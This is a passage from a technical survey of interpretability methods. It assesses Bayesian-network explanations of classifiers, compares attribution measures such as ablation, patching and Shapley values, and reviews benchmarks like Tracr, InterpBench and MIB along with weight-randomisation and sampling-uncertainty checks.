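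In the thesis, Alshareef attributes the zeros to the structure of the original classifier, in which each layer depends only on the previous one. That is true of direct dependence, but a change in the first layer can still alter the second, which alters the third. The test would give zeros even if the third layer depended strongly on the first.

The non-zero results are not evidence of an effect either. Suppose features A and B each have two intervals and always match in the recorded data. Shifting A in every example then reverses every entry in B's table, whether A determines B or both copy an earlier feature and A has no influence on B.

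### Adding the class label

Alshareef and colleagues describe a feature's importance as how much it influences the classifier's decision, but acknowledge that their model does not relate features to decisions. In the thesis, Alshareef tries to relate the two by adding a variable for the class label. This variable's table gives the share of training examples with each label for every combination of its parents' intervals. The Bayesian network can then classify images itself by choosing the most probable label.

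With nine features, each divided into four intervals, as parents of the label, the Bayesian network classified 93.08% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.38% for the original classifier. On small photographs, its accuracy was 63.02%, compared with 81.04% for the original. The label's table has 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations of intervals, and Alshareef found that anything larger took too much computation. For a smaller digit classifier, a Bayesian network with fifteen features reached 97.67% accuracy, almost the same as the classifier's 97.78%.

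The two models can have similar accuracy and still work differently. Alshareef also tested them on images altered to fool the original classifier. After one attack on the photographs, the original labelled 19.8% correctly and the Bayesian network 39.07%. Alshareef counts this as an advantage in robustness, but it also means that the two models disagreed on at least 19% of the images, which is a drawback if the Bayesian network is supposed to explain the original.

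Alshareef then computed a second set of weights from the share of test images whose label changed after shifting a feature. With two features per layer, the weights for the digit classifier ranged from 0.067 to 0.247, a wider spread than most of the distances gave. These weights measure changes in the Bayesian network's decision, not the classifier's. A shift may also produce a combination of intervals that no training image had, leaving the table with no data for choosing a label. In the cancelling network, shifting z₁ or z₂ alone always produces such a combination, because the two are equal on every input.

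The second set of weights also depends on which features are the label's parents. If only the last layer's features are parents, shifting an earlier feature changes no labels. In one such run, accuracy was 73.9% both before and after a shift in the second layer. When all the features were parents, the first feature of that layer had a weight of 0.160 in the digit classifier. The fifteen-feature model, which was the most accurate, used only the last layer's five features as parents, so the other ten would have a weight of zero.

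The thesis chooses a distance for the original method by looking for one that ranks the features in the same order as the label-based weights. In its example, five of the ten distances do. Four of the five always agree with one another because they all increase with the sum of the squared differences, so this result is weaker evidence than five independent matches would be. In two runs with the same settings on a classifier of clothing images, the procedure selected correlation distance once and L2 distance (the square root of that sum) once. The first feature of the first layer had the highest weight of twelve in one run (0.112) and the lowest in the other (0.060), though some of this difference may come from random sampling.

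### Detecting unusual inputs and choosing tests

The model is better suited to questions about the inputs than about what the classifier relies on. Berthier and colleagues propose flagging any input with a probability of zero. No training example can have a probability of zero, because each one contributes to the counts. But with tables as sparse as those above, an ordinary input could also match an empty entry and be flagged. To detect a gradual change in the inputs, they suggest fitting new tables to data collected during use and comparing them with the originals.

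Alshareef and colleagues tested whether the model's probabilities change when images are attacked. They used the two larger classifiers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with three features from each of three layers and five or ten intervals per feature. For each of six attacks, they altered 10,000 images and compared the probabilities before and after. All three distance measures they highlight showed a shift for every attack, except in some cases for the two versions of an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Switching between PCA, ICA and kernel PCA made no noticeable difference, but the choice of intervals mattered.

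These results give limited support for using the model as a monitor. The distances compare whole sets of 10,000 images, and in use nobody would have the unaltered version of each image to compare against. The paper does not report how often the model would detect a single attacked image or raise a false alarm. The experiment also does not use the importance weights, so it is not evidence that they are correct.

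The other main use is to check how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a classifier. Berthier and colleagues measure the share of each feature's intervals that the tests reach, then average these shares over the features. To improve this coverage, they calculate a small change to the pixels of an existing test image that should move a feature into an interval the tests have missed. If the classifier labels the new image differently from the original, it has probably made a mistake.

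In the thesis, Alshareef weights this average by importance and aims new tests at the features with the highest weights. In one pair of runs on the clothing classifier, weighted coverage rose from 0.79 to 0.91, while unweighted coverage rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Alshareef presents higher coverage as an advantage of the weights, but the two formulas can give different figures for the same tests. It is fairer to compare how many mislabelled images each method found, and Alshareef describes the two methods as comparable by that measure.

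## How importance scores are checked, and whether they agree

The table lists each unit's score under six measures, for the three example networks at the input (1, 1). The input (0, 0) is both the baseline and the altered run, and a positive score means that the unit raises the output.

| Measure | Cancelling | Either-or | Both-needed | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 2, −2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | the drop after setting one unit to 0 |
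| Gradient × activation | 2, −2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | the drop that the slope at (1, 1) predicts |
| Patching into the clean run | 2, −2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | the drop after giving one unit its altered value |
| Patching into the altered run | 2, −2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | the rise after giving one unit its clean value |
| Conductance | 2, −2, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | the part of the rise that passes through the unit as the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
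| Shapley value | 2, −2, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | the average rise from restoring the unit, over all orders |

All six measures agree on the cancelling network because its output is a weighted sum, in which each unit contributes the same amount whatever the others do. In the other two networks, the effect of one unit depends on whether the other is on. Ablation and patching into the clean run change one unit while the other stays on, and patching into the altered run restores one unit while the other stays off. Conductance and Shapley values divide the full rise of 1 equally between the two units.

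The right score depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to suppress a behaviour by switching off a single unit needs the ablation score. Patching into the altered run is better for finding every unit that could produce the behaviour, because ablation misses both units of the either-or network.

Agreement between two measures can also mean very little. Zero ablation and patching into the clean run match here because the altered value happens to be 0, which makes them the same calculation. Gradient times activation matches them only because the output changes linearly between each unit's actual value and 0. At the input (0.7, 0.7), the either-or network still outputs 1 with a gradient of 0, but setting one unit to 0 lowers the output to 0.7. The ablation score is then 0.3, while gradient times activation is still 0.

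Agreement varies just as much in language models. The two directions of patching rank attention heads almost identically for some pairs of prompts and quite differently for others. For sparse autoencoder latents, gradients agree with ablation far better than probes do. Guo and colleagues found that, among the latents a statistical test had selected, gradients identified the one with the largest steering effect more often than the test's score or the probe did. When they pooled all the prompts for a task instead of grouping them by answer and length, differences between the groups accounted for most of a typical probe coefficient.

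### Checking scores when nobody knows the right answer

For an ordinary network, nobody knows the true importance of a pixel or a hidden unit. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* that if we did, estimating importance would be an ordinary supervised learning problem. Researchers therefore usually remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much worse the network performs.

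This check favours measures that resemble removal, which is why gradient times activation beat conductance in the test on Inception. The result also depends on the replacement value. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests circuits by replacing all activations outside them with those from an altered prompt. On name completion in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had an error of 0.03 when it used the same replacement, but 0.29 with mean activations and 0.30 with optimal constants.

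Another possible check is whether the scores help people predict what a network will do. Leavitt and Morcos review two studies that tested this with heatmaps over the input. The heatmaps did not improve people's predictions in one study and helped only slightly in the other.

### Networks with planted mechanisms

Researchers can avoid the problem by building a network around a mechanism they have chosen. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it outputs 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

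Tracr draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each can take. It builds an MLP block for each operation that acts on one token at a time, and an attention head for each operation that combines tokens. It then arranges these in layers and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. In the "x" model, an MLP block marks which tokens are "x", and an attention head averages the marks. The architecture also requires an attention layer before these two components and an MLP block after them. The extra layer and block do nothing, so an importance measure should give both a score of zero.

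Networks built this way look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features never share units. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known mechanisms, using 85 Tracr programs and a simplified version of the name-completion circuit. Besides wrong answers, the training penalised two things:

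- After the researchers copied a component's activation from a run on another input, and did the same to the matching variable in the program, the network and the program gave different outputs.
- The output changed after they copied in an activation for a component that has no counterpart in the program.

An earlier training method lacked the second penalty, and components outside the intended circuit ended up affecting the output.

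Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of these models by checking whether each ranked connections inside the circuit above those outside it. ACDC, which removes connections and measures the effect directly, did better than a method that learns a mask over components. When one result from each of these two methods was paired at random, ACDC's was higher about 74% of the time. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly, perhaps because these models had very small gradients. A version of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good, but a test on 16 models could easily miss a real difference.

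This kind of answer key lists which components belong to the mechanism, but not how much each contributes. A key for the either-or network would include both units, so ablation's score of 0 for each would count as a miss.

The key can also depend on how the researchers intervene. When they replaced components outside the circuit with their mean activations, the output stayed the same, but setting some of them to zero changed it. This is probably because the training only penalised changes caused by activations from other inputs. A component outside the circuit could still add a constant that later layers depend on, and setting the component to zero removes that constant. The models are very small and each performs only one task, so a method that works on them may still fail on a large language model.

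### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* compares methods on language models that range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its main tasks are name completion, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One track tests methods for finding circuits. Each method scores the connections between components, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on up to all of them. At each size it computes the faithfulness f, the ratio that Marks and colleagues use for their graphs. A circuit that matches the full model has an f of 1, and one that does no better than a model with everything replaced has an f of 0. Two measures combine the results over all sizes:

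CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the share of connections kept. If a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, f can rise to, say, 1.5. This increases CPR, where higher is better, but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD, where 0 is best. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help with a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on that task.

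The table gives CMD for some of the methods. All of them use activations from altered prompts as replacements.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients, moving the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
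| Integrated Gradients, moving the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |

Integrated Gradients with a moving input had the best average on both CMD and CPR. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. On a model with a planted circuit, exact patching had a 0.28 probability of scoring a connection in the circuit above one outside it, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best method.

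*MIB* offers two possible reasons. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, and separate effects may not predict what happens when many connections are missing, as with the units of the either-or network.

A shared task invited researchers to improve on these results. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that the best entry on CPR averaged the scores of four methods. It reached 2.43 on names in GPT-2 small, up from the previous best of 2.30, and 1.88 on names in Qwen, up from 1.63. Another entry recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose scores changed sign. It generally did best on CMD, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Its CPR on that task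 was higher, at 1.22 compared with 1.00. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall and that the best choice depends on the metric.

*MIB*'s other track tests whether a set of features represents a particular variable. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If some features represent the carry, copying their values from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of these tests in which the model gives the predicted answer. The table shows averages over layers.

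| Features | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 | Position of the right choice, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 75 | 54 | 77 |
| Selected units | 66 | 47 | 63 |
| Selected principal components | 63 | 37 | 52 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder latents | 64 | 38 | 51 |
| The whole activation vector | 48 | 35 | 44 |

Sparse autoencoder latents scored no higher than plain units. The trained directions scored highest, but they were trained to maximise this same score, which partly explains their lead. In the shared task, adding a nonlinear step to that training raised the score for continents in Llama from 75 to 83 or 84. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

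### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any mechanism that a method finds in it is spurious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs of people. The paper reports a similar result for a language model. A probe on a copy of BERT with random weights could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. Random layers still pass on some information about which words are in the text, and that can be enough for a probe.

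In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps for image classifiers depend on the network's weights. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Plain gradient heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave nearly the same heatmap even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of the object stayed visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values.

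Hidden-layer scores can have the same weakness. Randomising only the layers after the one being scored leaves its activations unchanged, so gradient times activation will usually rank a unit with an activation of 10 above one with an activation of 0.1, whatever the later layers compute. The original Bayesian-network weights of Alshareef and colleagues would fail this test completely, because they depend only on the recorded activations.

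A method can also fail the test because of the task. If a photograph contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce heatmaps that highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on these images.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using the random network as a statistical control and counting a finding only if the score is clearly higher in the trained network than in random copies. A more specific control is to randomise a single block, which tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. Another is to rotate a layer's coordinates at random, as Zhou and colleagues did, which tests whether the result depends on the individual units. *Dead Salmons* calls passing such tests a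 low bar. All six measures in the opening table depend on the weights of the later layers, and they still disagree with one another.

### Retraining after removal

Deleting pixels can lower accuracy because information is missing or just because the altered images look strange. Hooker and colleagues devised ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate these causes. They ranked the pixels of every image in ImageNet with an importance measure, replaced the top-ranked ones with a constant colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. The new network learns that the constant colour carries no information, so any remaining loss of accuracy should come from the missing pixels.

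The original network was 76.2% accurate. A network retrained on images with a random 90% of the pixels replaced still reached 63.7%. Replacing the pixels that gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy less than replacing random ones. Averaging the squared scores over many noisy copies of each image identified important pixels far better than random choice.

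Retraining after deleting a hidden unit would show whether the architecture can perform well with one unit fewer, not whether the original network used that unit. Deleting a pixel removes its information unless other pixels also carry it, but the input still contains everything that a deleted hidden unit computed. A network trained from scratch can therefore learn to compute the same feature in another unit, and its unit 17 has no particular connection to unit 17 in the original.

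Retraining only the later layers keeps the units' identities, but it tests whether the other units contain enough information to replace the missing one, which is a different question. In the cancelling network, removing z₁ and refitting the output weights gives 0·z₂ + z₃, which matches the original output on every input. After retraining, z₁ and z₂ therefore score 0, although each changed the original output by 2.

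Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, train a network once, on a mixture of normal images and images with random parts blacked out, and compare importance measures on that network. They rate each measure by how much faster the class score falls when they delete the most important pixels first instead of the least important. On photographs of food, this training raised Integrated Gradients' rating from 11.6 to 67.7, moving it from eighth to second among nine measures. Much of its poor performance without this training seems to have come from the network's reaction to unfamiliar images.

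Something similar might work for hidden units, since dropout trains a network to work with units missing. But it would also change the network, so it can't help explain a model that already exists.

### Uncertainty from limited samples

Most importance scores are averages over a sample of prompts or images. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* calculates how far such an average may be from its true value. For scores between 0 and 1, a sample of n gives an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

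n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 samples, and an error of at most 0.01 takes more than 18,000.

This formula assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, researchers often look at results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear, which makes a lucky result more likely. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. A simple version has a wider margin, 0.070 after 2,000 samples, compared with 0.030 for a sample size fixed in advance.

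A better version imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true average is not m. After n scores Y₁, Y₂, … , the gambler has

K(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

where each λ is a stake chosen before seeing the next score. If m is the true average, the chance that K(m) ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. One can therefore rule out every m for which it does. When the scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values of m, and the interval is narrow.

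*Certified Interventional Fidelity* applies both versions to name-completion circuits in GPT-2 small. Restoring three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the clean run's logit difference, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. After 2,000 prompts, the margin of error was about 7 percentage points with the simple version and about 0.5 with the betting version. Even with the betting version, the two circuits' intervals overlap. Testing both circuits on the same prompts and analysing the difference on each prompt would be more sensitive. The paper counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so these averages would not show whether a circuit overshoots on some prompts.

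Ranking many components adds another source of error. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so we would expect about seven of their 95% intervals to miss the true value. The highest score is also more likely than the others to be an overestimate. A standard correction divides δ by the number of components, which raises the required sample size per head from 738 to about 1,730 for a margin of 0.05.

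A larger sample doesn't make a score apply to other interventions. In one test, the paper compared a digit classifier with a smaller version that kept 256 of a layer's 512 units. It swapped some of the units' activations in both networks with those from another image and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer as each other. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% when the chance was 50%.
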